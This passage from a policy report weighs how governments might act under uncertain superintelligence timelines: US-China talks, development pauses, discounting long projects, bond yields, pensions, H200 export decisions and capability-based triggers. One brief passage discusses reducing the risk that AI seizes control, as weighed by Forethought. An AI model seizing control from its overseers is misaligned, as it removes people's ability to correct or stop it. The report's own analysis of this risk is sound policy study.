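| When | What was reported | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | US announcement; a White House fact sheet covers the channel |
| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
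| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account |

Voice of America found that none of the written statements released after the November talks included Bessent's point. Even if both leaders did agree to it, it concerns how armies use AI rather than how quickly companies develop it. The incident channel is more practical, because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, which would be a first step towards something like Plan A. Neither government has announced that it is doing so.

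### Which options could start in time

| Option | Who could check it | Who could enforce it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay by one company | Evaluators inside the company, if it lets them | The company | None |
| Limits agreed by companies | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Months, or longer if courts object |
| Compulsory waiting period | Embedded evaluators and a government agency | The agency | An act of Congress, then staff and rules |
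| Plan A | Inspectors, then new technical tools | Each government, by threatening to resume development | Negotiations, plus 1–2 years for the tools |
| National project | Its own government; rivals would have to spy | Its own government | Months for a takeover, years for secure hardware |
| Deterrence | Intelligence services | Rival governments, by sabotage | Little for cyberattacks, longer to agree on red lines |

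The quickest options are the weakest. If the United States and China signed an agreement in early 2027, they wouldn't have the tools to check what each other's chips were computing until 2028 or 2029. When Plan A came out, its scenario put superintelligence in 2030, but by November the people who wrote it thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the deal they want would come too late unless a faster measure held AI back in the meantime.

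Lifland proposes that the United States pause first and negotiate afterwards. He hopes that a pause would allow more time and persuade China that the offer was serious. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. The pause could begin at once, and inspectors could start counting chips long before the more advanced tools were ready. But the American lead is a matter of months and talks might take years, so the United States would soon have to decide whether China was really negotiating or just using the time to catch up.

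## What happens to policies that take many years to pay off?

A government that expects superintelligence within a few years has less reason to start projects that take fifteen years to produce benefits. By then AI may have made the benefits worthless, or nobody may be alive to enjoy them. But the benefits could be worth much more if the project supplies something AI needs.

Suppose a project costs 100 today and returns 15 a year from year 5 to year 20. At a 4% discount rate, the returns are worth

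$$\sum_{t=5}^{20} \frac{15}{1.04^{t}} \approx 149$$

today, so the project is a good investment. Now suppose that each year brings a 15% chance that all later returns become worthless. The return in year $t$ survives with probability $0.85^t$, and the total falls to

$$\sum_{t=5}^{20} 15\left(\frac{0.85}{1.04}\right)^{t} \approx 29$$

The long wait causes much of the loss in value, because there is a 56% chance that the returns will become worthless before the first one is due.

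| Annual chance that returns become worthless | Who might use it | Value of the returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Someone who ignores AI | 149 |
| 1.7% | The expert panel, which in effect gave AGI a 20% chance by 2039 | 123 |
| 3.5% | Nobody in particular; the project just breaks even | 100 |
| 4.4% | Toby Ord | 90 |
| 15% | Someone with even odds on the next four to five years | 29 |

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. His median is 2038. Few people would call that a short timeline, but this project would still fail if transformative AI arrived then and made its returns worthless.

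That "if" matters as much as the date. Let $m$ be what the returns are worth after AI transforms the economy, as a multiple of what they would otherwise have been. With the 15% annual chance, the project is worth about

$$29 + 121m$$

The project breaks even when $m$ is 0.59. If AI doubles the returns, the project is worth about 270, far more than it would be worth without AI. So a government first has to work out whether AI would raise or lower the value of what it is building.

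### Factories and power stations

A chip factory announced now would start large-scale production around 2031, if it took as long as TSMC's first plant in Arizona. Nuclear reactors take longer to build. Builders started work on two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, neither kind of project could help a country reach it first.

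Both could still be very valuable afterwards. AI workers run on chips and electricity, so $m$ is probably above 1 for each. The rise in H200 rental prices during 2025 suggests that more capable AI can make old hardware more valuable. The main risk is that AI could soon design much better chips or factories, though somebody would still have to build them.

A power station is a safer investment than a factory built for AI chips. If AI falls short of expectations, the power station can supply homes and ordinary industry, while the factory may lose most of its orders. Fortune (2026) reported that the credit-rating agency Moody's projects $3 trillion of investment related to data centres over five years and expects the boom to place massive demands on power grids. A government can therefore see value in more generating capacity even if it doesn't believe in superintelligence.

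### Education and training

Education is more exposed, because much of its financial return comes from wages. A child who starts school at five in 2027 will leave at 18 in 2040. At the same 15% annual risk and 4% discount rate, a short course that raises earnings for the next ten years keeps 48% of its value, while a four-year degree that raises earnings over the following 40 years keeps 12%.

A different problem with short courses is that nobody knows what to teach. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* notes that policymakers often discuss retraining, but it is unclear which industries workers should retrain for. If AI takes over a job next year, a course for that job is wasted, even if it would otherwise have paid off quickly.

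If AI displaces many workers but new jobs keep appearing, training could become more valuable. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) describes a scenario in which AI keeps about 3 million Americans out of work at any given time. American unemployment insurance typically replaces about half of a worker's wage for 26 weeks, and learning a new occupation can take longer than that. Displaced workers have fared badly in the past without more help. For example, ten years after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in worse-paid work or to have stopped working.

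The effect on education is therefore uncertain, and it depends more on whether people still have jobs than on how capable AI is. Schools would still be valuable for things that don't depend on wages, such as teaching children to read and to live with other people.

### Would interest rates give a warning?

The 4% discount rate could itself change. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise sharply if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. So do people who expect to be dead. With less saving, borrowers have to offer more. Economists usually write the relationship roughly as

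$$r = \rho + \gamma g + \delta$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the growth of consumption, $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer, and $\delta$ is the annual risk of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30%, the level Chow and colleagues use to define a good transformation, adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate. A 15% annual risk of extinction adds 15.

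Data from inflation-linked bonds in four countries and forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 support the theory, with higher expected growth going with higher long-term real rates. But no country has sustained growth anywhere near 30%, so conclusions about AI depend mostly on the theory rather than the data.

Investors who are merely unsure would push rates up much less. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in $T$ years, and let $P$ be the chance that money will by then be nearly worthless to its owner, through either abundance or extinction. The annual yield should rise by about

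$$\frac{-\ln(1-P)}{T}$$

For a ten-year bond, even odds add about 7 percentage points, and a 10% chance adds about 1.

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, when long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly wrong. Rates have since risen a good deal. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds has averaged 1.9% since 2023, up from 0.4%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Yardeni Says AI Buildout Is Adding To Inflation Pressure*. *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reports that the yield reached 2.90% at an auction on 19 November, the highest auction result since July 2002. It was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

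If AI explained the whole percentage point above the recent average, investors would see roughly a 10% chance of abundance or extinction within ten years. AI probably explains much less. The bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and more to inflation and government deficits, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. If the same share applied here, the implied chance would be about 2%.

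Even some of AI's share has little to do with superintelligence. ING attributes about 70% of it to hopes for faster growth and 25% to AI companies' borrowing. That borrowing raises interest rates whether or not the companies' plans succeed. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that large technology companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025.

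Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the original argument, said in March that markets still didn't expect anything like 30% growth soon. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he added that a rise to 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates. Yields have risen since that interview but are still lower than in July 2002, when hardly any investors were thinking about superintelligence.

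One objection to the theory, from Decker (2025) in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, is that AI could create new and much better things to buy. If a dollar will buy a cure for ageing in 2040, people may save more for 2040, which would lower rates. Another objection is that investors who expect transformative AI can't easily profit from being right. A bet against bonds pays off when they are either dead or so rich that the gains matter little to them. They can spend more of their own money now, but a few people doing so won't move the world's interest rates.

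The evidence that fits the simple theory least well comes from bond yields around the release of new AI models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AGI sooner, when the simple theory predicts that yields should rise.

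Investors may have taken the releases as a sign that consumption would grow more slowly, or that an extreme outcome was less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations compatible with faster growth. AI's gains might go to wealthy households that save a lot, or future tax revenue might make government debt safer. They can't tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

Today's interest rates are fairly good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth or extinction within ten years, but poor evidence about when a laboratory will build superintelligence, which could happen well before either. Investors may also be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have.

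Higher rates make slow projects less attractive whatever causes them. At a discount rate of 6% the example project is worth 120, and at 8% it is worth 98, less than its cost, before any allowance for AI making the returns worthless. (If a rate already includes the risk of extinction, an analyst shouldn't subtract that risk a second time.)

### Public debt and pensions

Fast growth would make existing government debt easier to carry. Official projections show US federal debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, debt would instead reach about 136%.

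Most of that improvement may not happen. About 30 of the 39 points come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security sets new retirees' pensions according to past wages but then raises them only with prices, so in a boom their pensions would fall behind wages. Congress has usually kept taxes, and most spending outside the largest benefit programmes, roughly in line with GDP, and it might well do so again.

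People who expect an intelligence explosion also expect growth to rise by far more than half a point a year. Such fast growth could shrink the debt quickly, but investors could demand higher interest rates as soon as they expect it, while the extra tax revenue would come only once it happens. With debt at about 100% of GDP, each extra percentage point of interest eventually costs the government about 1% of GDP a year. If AI replaces workers, the government also loses the taxes they paid. Moody's thinks this loss could match or exceed the tax revenue AI adds in other ways, according to Fortune.

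A government that borrows heavily now because it expects superintelligence to make the debt easy to repay is betting that growth will come soon and that it will manage to tax those who profit from it. If it loses the bet, it will have a larger debt without the revenue it expected. Dynan and colleagues find that standard theory doesn't settle whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits.

Pension reform is slower still. A 1983 law raised the age for a full Social Security pension to 67, and the first people subject to the full increase will turn 67 in 2027. A similar law passed now might not take full effect until the 2070s. It could also turn out to be the wrong reform. Dynan and colleagues suggest that if AI caused a permanent shortage of jobs, the government might want people to retire earlier. In that case $m$ is negative, and the government would have to reverse the reform.

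### Laws that arrive late

The European Union's AI Act shows how long legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as August 2028 for AI built into certain products.

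If superintelligence has a 15% chance of arriving each year, a law that takes five years has a 44% chance of being in force before superintelligence arrives, and a law that takes one year has an 85% chance. But a good law passed in time would matter more with superintelligence than without it. So a short timeline is a reason to pass laws sooner, and perhaps to make them simpler, rather than to give up on them.

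Agencies can act faster than legislatures. The November 2026 rule on rented chips took effect three days after BIS released it. But the next administration can undo such rules just as quickly, as happened to the AI Diffusion Rule.

Ord warns against waiting for experts to agree, because the uncertainty probably won't clear up until events are already under way. By then, governments would have time only for what he calls "knee-jerk" responses.

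### What to start now, and what neglect would cost

The one real advantage Dynan and colleagues see in waiting is that the government could aim its help at whatever problems appear. But they note that much of the debate about the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, came after the damage was entrenched. They suggest that the government could start small programmes now, such as better support for displaced workers and modest public purchases of company shares, and expand them if necessary. Congress could also pass laws that take effect automatically, for example if unemployment stays above a set level.

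AI Frontiers recommends early spending on labour-market data, simpler benefit systems and the means to pay people quickly, since many governments lacked these when they had to distribute Covid relief. *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023) recommends that policymakers track AI's performance on work tasks, investment in AI, its adoption, and changes in wages and productivity. None of this costs much compared with a factory or a pension system, and most of it would be useful in an ordinary recession. Dynan and colleagues think their suggestions might not cost much if AI's effects turned out to be mild, but they didn't estimate the cost.

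Expecting superintelligence too soon can also lead governments to reject worthwhile projects. A government that rejects the example project because of a 15% annual risk that doesn't exist gives up a net gain of 49. If it rejects every road, school and research programme for the same reason, the country will be poorer in 2040, without superintelligence to make up for the loss. Briefly's *How AI is making us think short-term* quotes a writer who worries that people are already losing interest in the problems of the next five or ten years because they assume superintelligence will have changed everything.

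Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might arrive too soon for the book to matter. He now often meets people who work on those risks because they read it. A new book would need about five years to have much effect, and he forecasts a four in five chance that AGI is at least that far away.

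## How should a government choose policies when the date is unknown?

Governments have to decide whether to allow chip sales to China before anyone knows when superintelligence will arrive. Better forecasts would help, but a government can choose sensibly without them if it works out how much harm each mistake would do, which mistakes it could undo, and what evidence should change its mind.

### Eight possible worlds

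In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman argue that confident advice about AI usually depends on hidden assumptions. They make these assumptions explicit with three questions. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time? Will breakthroughs be hard or easy for rivals to copy? Is China racing to build the best models, or concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances? Two possible answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

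| World | Superintelligence | Copying | China | Advice on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten them as far as officials can enforce, across the whole chip supply chain |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | Not racing | None explicit; protect model weights, compute and key staff |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Racing | Useful for buying time if China copies models, nearly useless if it has good chips of its own |
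| 4 | Yes | Easy | Not racing | None explicit; use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others |
| 5 | No | Hard | Racing | Keep them to slow China, but don't let them hinder the spread of American AI |
| 6 | No | Hard | Not racing | None explicit; share AI with partners but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Racing | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American AI |
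| 8 | No | Easy | Not racing | None explicit; make American and allied systems the world's default |

Sullivan and Feldman give no explicit advice on export controls for worlds in which China isn't racing. This is a problem because the evidence from 2026 fits World 4, one of those worlds, fairly well. AI progress hasn't levelled off, Chinese companies copy American models with some success, and the Chinese government has turned away H200s. Sullivan might think China is racing, however. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reported that in October he and another speaker described a tight race, and that he put the American lead at about six months.

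The table also shows that a plateau in AI progress wouldn't be enough to justify selling. If copying were hard and China were racing, Sullivan and Feldman would keep the controls even without superintelligence. The Brookings commentary used their framework to argue for looser controls if superintelligence isn't imminent, but that conclusion also requires copying to be easy or China not to be racing.

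American policy can change which row applies. For example, tighter controls make copying harder. Sullivan and Feldman also expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reaches superintelligence first.

They advise officials to pick the scenario they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the most dangerous scenarios, even if those are less likely. They don't say how likely a dangerous scenario has to be to justify a hedge.

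### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can supply that number. Let $p$ be the chance that superintelligence arrives while the chips still matter. If it does, selling them does a loss of $L$ to the United States. If it doesn't, selling brings a gain of $G$. Refusing is better when

$$pL > (1-p)G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1 + L/G}$$

| Loss compared with gain ($L/G$) | Refuse if $p$ is above |
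|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 100 | 1% |

A government can therefore have good reason to refuse even if it thinks superintelligence is unlikely. If the ratio is 20 to 1, a chance of just over 5% is enough.

H200s installed in early 2027 would matter for perhaps four years, until newer chips made them a negligible part of China's computing power. The annual chances used earlier for long-term investments give rough values of $p$ over that time. They come to 7% for the expert panel, 16% for Toby Ord and 48% for someone with even odds on the next four to five years. The panel would refuse to sell if the loss were more than 14 times the gain, Ord if it were more than five times, and the person with the earliest date if it were even slightly larger. (The forecasts are for different milestones, none of them exactly superintelligence.)

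The highest of these probabilities is about seven times the lowest. Estimates of $L/G$ could easily differ by more than that, so two people who agree on the date may still disagree about the sale.

### How much difference does a sale make?

The loss from selling, $L$, should include only the harm that the sale adds. The easiest mistake is to count everything at stake in superintelligence. Suppose, with invented figures, that China reaching superintelligence first would cost the United States $10 trillion, and that selling a batch of chips would otherwise gain it $5 billion. Someone who set $L$ at the full $10 trillion would refuse to sell even if the chance of superintelligence were only 0.05%.

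But the sale might not change whether China wins. If it raises China's chance of winning by one percentage point, $L$ is $100 billion, which is 20 times $G$, and the threshold is about 5%. If it raises that chance by only a tenth of a point, $L$ is twice $G$ and the threshold is 33%. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so the calculation can't give a precise answer, but it does show that the two sides need to argue about how much the sale would raise China's chance of winning.

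Estimates of how much the chips would help China vary widely. Soon after the H200 decision, the Council on Foreign Relations said that looser exports could advance China's domestic AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. The chips licensed by May would have supplied only two and a half to eight months of growth. The Council's estimate may be higher because the Council assumed more sales or measured China's computing power more narrowly.

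China's refusal to import most of the chips has little effect on the threshold, because it hardly changes the ratio of $L$ to $G$. If only a tenth of the chips arrive, both fall to about a tenth of their former values, so the decision matters less.

Export controls could also make the outcome worse. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played the United States, China and other participants in an AI race. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A moderator's ruling is weak evidence of what China would do, and refusing one batch of chips is milder than blocking them all, but a government should still allow for the possibility.

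Suppose that, if superintelligence arrives, there is a 60% chance that refusing avoids a loss of 20 times $G$ and a 40% chance that it causes a loss of the same size by provoking China. The expected benefit of refusing is then

$$0.6 \times 20G - 0.4 \times 20G = 4G$$

which raises the threshold from 5% to 20%. If the two effects were equally likely, they would cancel, and no value of $p$ would justify refusing on these grounds.

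$G$ could also be negative. Even without superintelligence, the chips might help the Chinese military enough to outweigh the value of the sale. Sullivan and Feldman seem to think so for World 5, since they would keep the export controls there. Anyone who agrees should refuse to sell, no matter when they expect superintelligence.

### Which decisions can a government undo?

The calculation so far assumes that the government must choose once and for all. But it can refuse a sale this year and approve it next year, whereas it can't recall chips already running in China.

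Suppose the government could wait a year and learn whether superintelligence was coming. If it wasn't, the government would sell then, having lost a share $c$ of the gain because of the delay. Waiting is better than selling now when

$$pL > (1-p)\,cG$$

This condition is the same as the earlier one, except that the loss from delay replaces the whole gain. If $L$ is three times $G$, the threshold under the earlier condition is 25%, so a government that put $p$ at 20% would sell. But if a year's delay would lose only a quarter of the gain, the threshold for waiting is about 8%, and the same government should wait.

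The example's assumptions favour waiting, because a year may not settle the question. Even METR's team inside Anthropic couldn't agree on how fast research there was speeding up. Waiting a year may also lose much more than a quarter of the gain. If Huawei starts mass-producing a chip as good as the H200 in 2027, Chinese companies that have switched to it may never return to Nvidia. Mediafax's *Cum folosesc firmele chineze cipurile Nvidia fără să le cumpere* notes that Chinese companies need more Huawei chips for the same computing power, but can afford them because electricity is cheap in China and the state subsidises the chips.

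So refusing to sell isn't fully reversible either. For the H200, though, losing sales is probably a smaller worry than supplying the chips. China already prefers its own suppliers and has blocked most imports, so the United States may have little of that market to lose by waiting.

A government can revoke an export licence more easily than it can recover chips that have been delivered. When Nvidia stopped its shipments in November, Chinese companies kept the chips they already had. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes an analyst who thinks the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' present operations for six to 12 months. He expects the companies to have more trouble when they need bigger clusters to train their next flagship models.

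Frequent reversals weaken one of the main reasons for selling chips to China, which is to make it depend on Nvidia. The same article quotes a former Chinese trade researcher who says that the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Chinese companies that expect this will keep developing alternatives even while they can buy American chips. A government that wants China to stay dependent has to allow sales reliably, so it gives up some of its freedom to stop them.

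Renting out chips is a compromise, since they stay where the United States or a friendly government can reach them. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, argues that letting Chinese developers use overseas data centres was a deliberate trade-off rather than a loophole. This access drew their business away from Chinese chipmakers and may have let the United States see some of what they were doing.

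But the American government has been slow to use that control. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that its licence rules still covered Chinese companies abroad, but let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice. Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that BIS hadn't defined "bona fide". The November rule was the first to set a deadline.

That deadline shows that a government can end a rental within about three months, but other countries bear much of the cost. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Data centre owners who lose those tenants may be reluctant to rely on American rules again.

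### Should governments plan for early dates or late ones?

A government can't prepare equally well for every date. Even the most likely date may be unlikely, though officials often plan for it. In his essay for Forethought, Ord splits Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by US presidential term. The forecast gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. On those figures, an administration that planned only for the next term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

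Ord also warns officials against choosing whichever credible date suits them. He compares officials who do this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also think it might not erupt.

There is a good case for giving early dates more weight than their probability alone justifies. If superintelligence comes soon, few other people will have had time to prepare, so each useful measure is likely to make more difference. A reply to the essay from Forethought adds that work aimed at early dates usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes soon.

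Later dates have other advantages. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI takes over all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, a small programme can grow, researchers can learn more about what works, and takeoff will probably be slower. Lowering the risk that AI seizes control is also worth more if the future under human control would be better. Forethought estimates that this future would be worth 30–50% more if the date were 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a sudden early takeoff is more likely to concentrate power among a few people.

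A measure therefore has to reduce the risk by up to 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case to do the same good. The group thinks that people who can start useful work immediately may well achieve this, while those with money to give can do more if AI arrives later, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. It calls the work a rough research note, and its comparison with 2045 depends heavily on expecting authoritarian governments to have more influence by then. The distinction between what can be done immediately and what takes time still applies to governments, which can refuse a licence or improve the security of model weights now but need years to build up a new research programme.

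To divide its effort, a government could multiply the probability of each period by how much it could achieve if AI arrived then. Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, a 40% chance in the 2030s and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. If a given effort does three times as much good in the early case as in the 2030s, and half as much in the late case, the weights are

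$$0.2 \times 3 = 0.6, \qquad 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4, \qquad 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$$

and half the effort should go to early dates, although they have only a one in five chance. Without the adjustment, they would get a fifth. These multipliers are invented too, but they show how a government could reasonably prepare for 2028 while thinking it will probably be wrong.

A government can plan for both early and late arrival by refusing to export chips to China now and setting a date to reconsider. Ord points out that by 2035 export controls would have given China 13 years to build its own chip industry, and may have put China ahead. He says the Biden White House considered this danger when it designed the controls but was focused on earlier dates. A scheduled review wouldn't remove the danger, but it would keep the government from continuing a policy designed for 2028 out of habit. Mowshowitz similarly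 thinks any plan for AI should work if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and have a fallback if it doesn't.

Some measures are worth taking no matter when superintelligence arrives. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems and track AI progress. The Institute for Progress wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. If superintelligence never arrived, this spending would be a small waste compared with the billions of dollars at stake in chip sales.

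Some precautions have greater downsides. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can justify almost any spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Badly designed rules could protect large AI companies from smaller competitors and discourage useful research, and nobody could measure how many inventions were lost as a result.

### What should change the government's mind?

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if AI reaches a certain level. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) explains that such "if-then" rules let a government settle who acts and how without predicting when AI will reach that level. The Institute for Progress would use such a rule to slow AI research. If a company crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from automated research to safety work or to serving customers.

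Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that plans based on a late date need revising. One is AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, and the other is AI doing more than half of AI research.

AI may reach the level needed for multiweek projects soon. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, roughly three times METR's longest measured horizon of 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 80 hours around May 2027. At the older pace of seven months, it would do so around October. (Both dates are for a 50% success rate.)

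The 50% threshold for research is much harder to apply, because the result depends on what is counted. Google DeepMind would have crossed it if the measure were code written by AI, but not if it were only code changes that need no human help. A government would have to choose the measure before companies had a reason to argue for the one that suited them.

The American lead has the same problem. Sullivan puts it at about six months and the Institute for Progress at about eight, while The Cipher Brief says it has shrunk to two or three. A rule that tightened controls when the lead fell below five months would already apply under The Cipher Brief's estimate but not under the other two.

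The table lists some possible triggers. The multiweek and 50% thresholds are from Sarma and colleagues, and the rest are illustrations.

| What to measure | Possible trigger | Response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of software project AI can do alone | Several weeks | Suspend new chip licences for review | Test projects are tidier than real ones |
| AI's share of AI research | Over 50% | The same, and require companies to report more | No agreed way to count it |
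| Pace of progress inside companies | Twice the earlier rate at two or more companies | Review large rentals to Chinese companies | Inspectors need private data |
| Chinese models' hacking ability | As good as Claude Mythos Preview | Speed up repairs to critical software | China may keep its best model secret |
| Chinese chip production | Huawei has unsold chips as good as the H200 | Consider loosening the limit | Outsiders have to estimate output |
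| Unemployment | Above a set level for three months | Extend benefits automatically | Workers have already lost their jobs |

Sarma and colleagues don't want such thresholds to set off automatic responses. They note that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody could foresee. But a trigger does little good if officials can always explain it away. A reasonable compromise would be for a threshold to force a decision but leave the outcome open. For example, chip licences could lapse when AI crossed a threshold unless a named official renewed them and published the reasons.

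Thresholds also go out of date. LawAI explains that a limit based on training compute may stop working as algorithms improve, or as companies distill models or use more compute to run models rather than train them. In export policy, a limit on processing power failed to account for how useful the H20 chip's fast memory was. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and recommends letting lawmakers replace the measure as well as change the number.

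Timing is a more serious problem for chip sales. If the United States sold H200s throughout 2027 and AI crossed a threshold that December, the government could stop the next shipment, but the chips already in China would keep running until about 2030. To prevent that, the trigger would have to stop sales years before superintelligence, when the evidence was still unclear. Triggers therefore work much better for rented chips, which the government can cut off within months, than for chips sold outright.

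In an intelligence explosion, even a few months may be too long for a government to take over a decision. Chan and colleagues argue that governments would have much less time to adapt, and recommend that they speed up their decision-making beforehand, partly by finding safe ways to use AI for it. Sullivan and Feldman want a plan ready for each of the eight possible worlds they describe, with intelligence agencies watching for signs of a shift from one to another.
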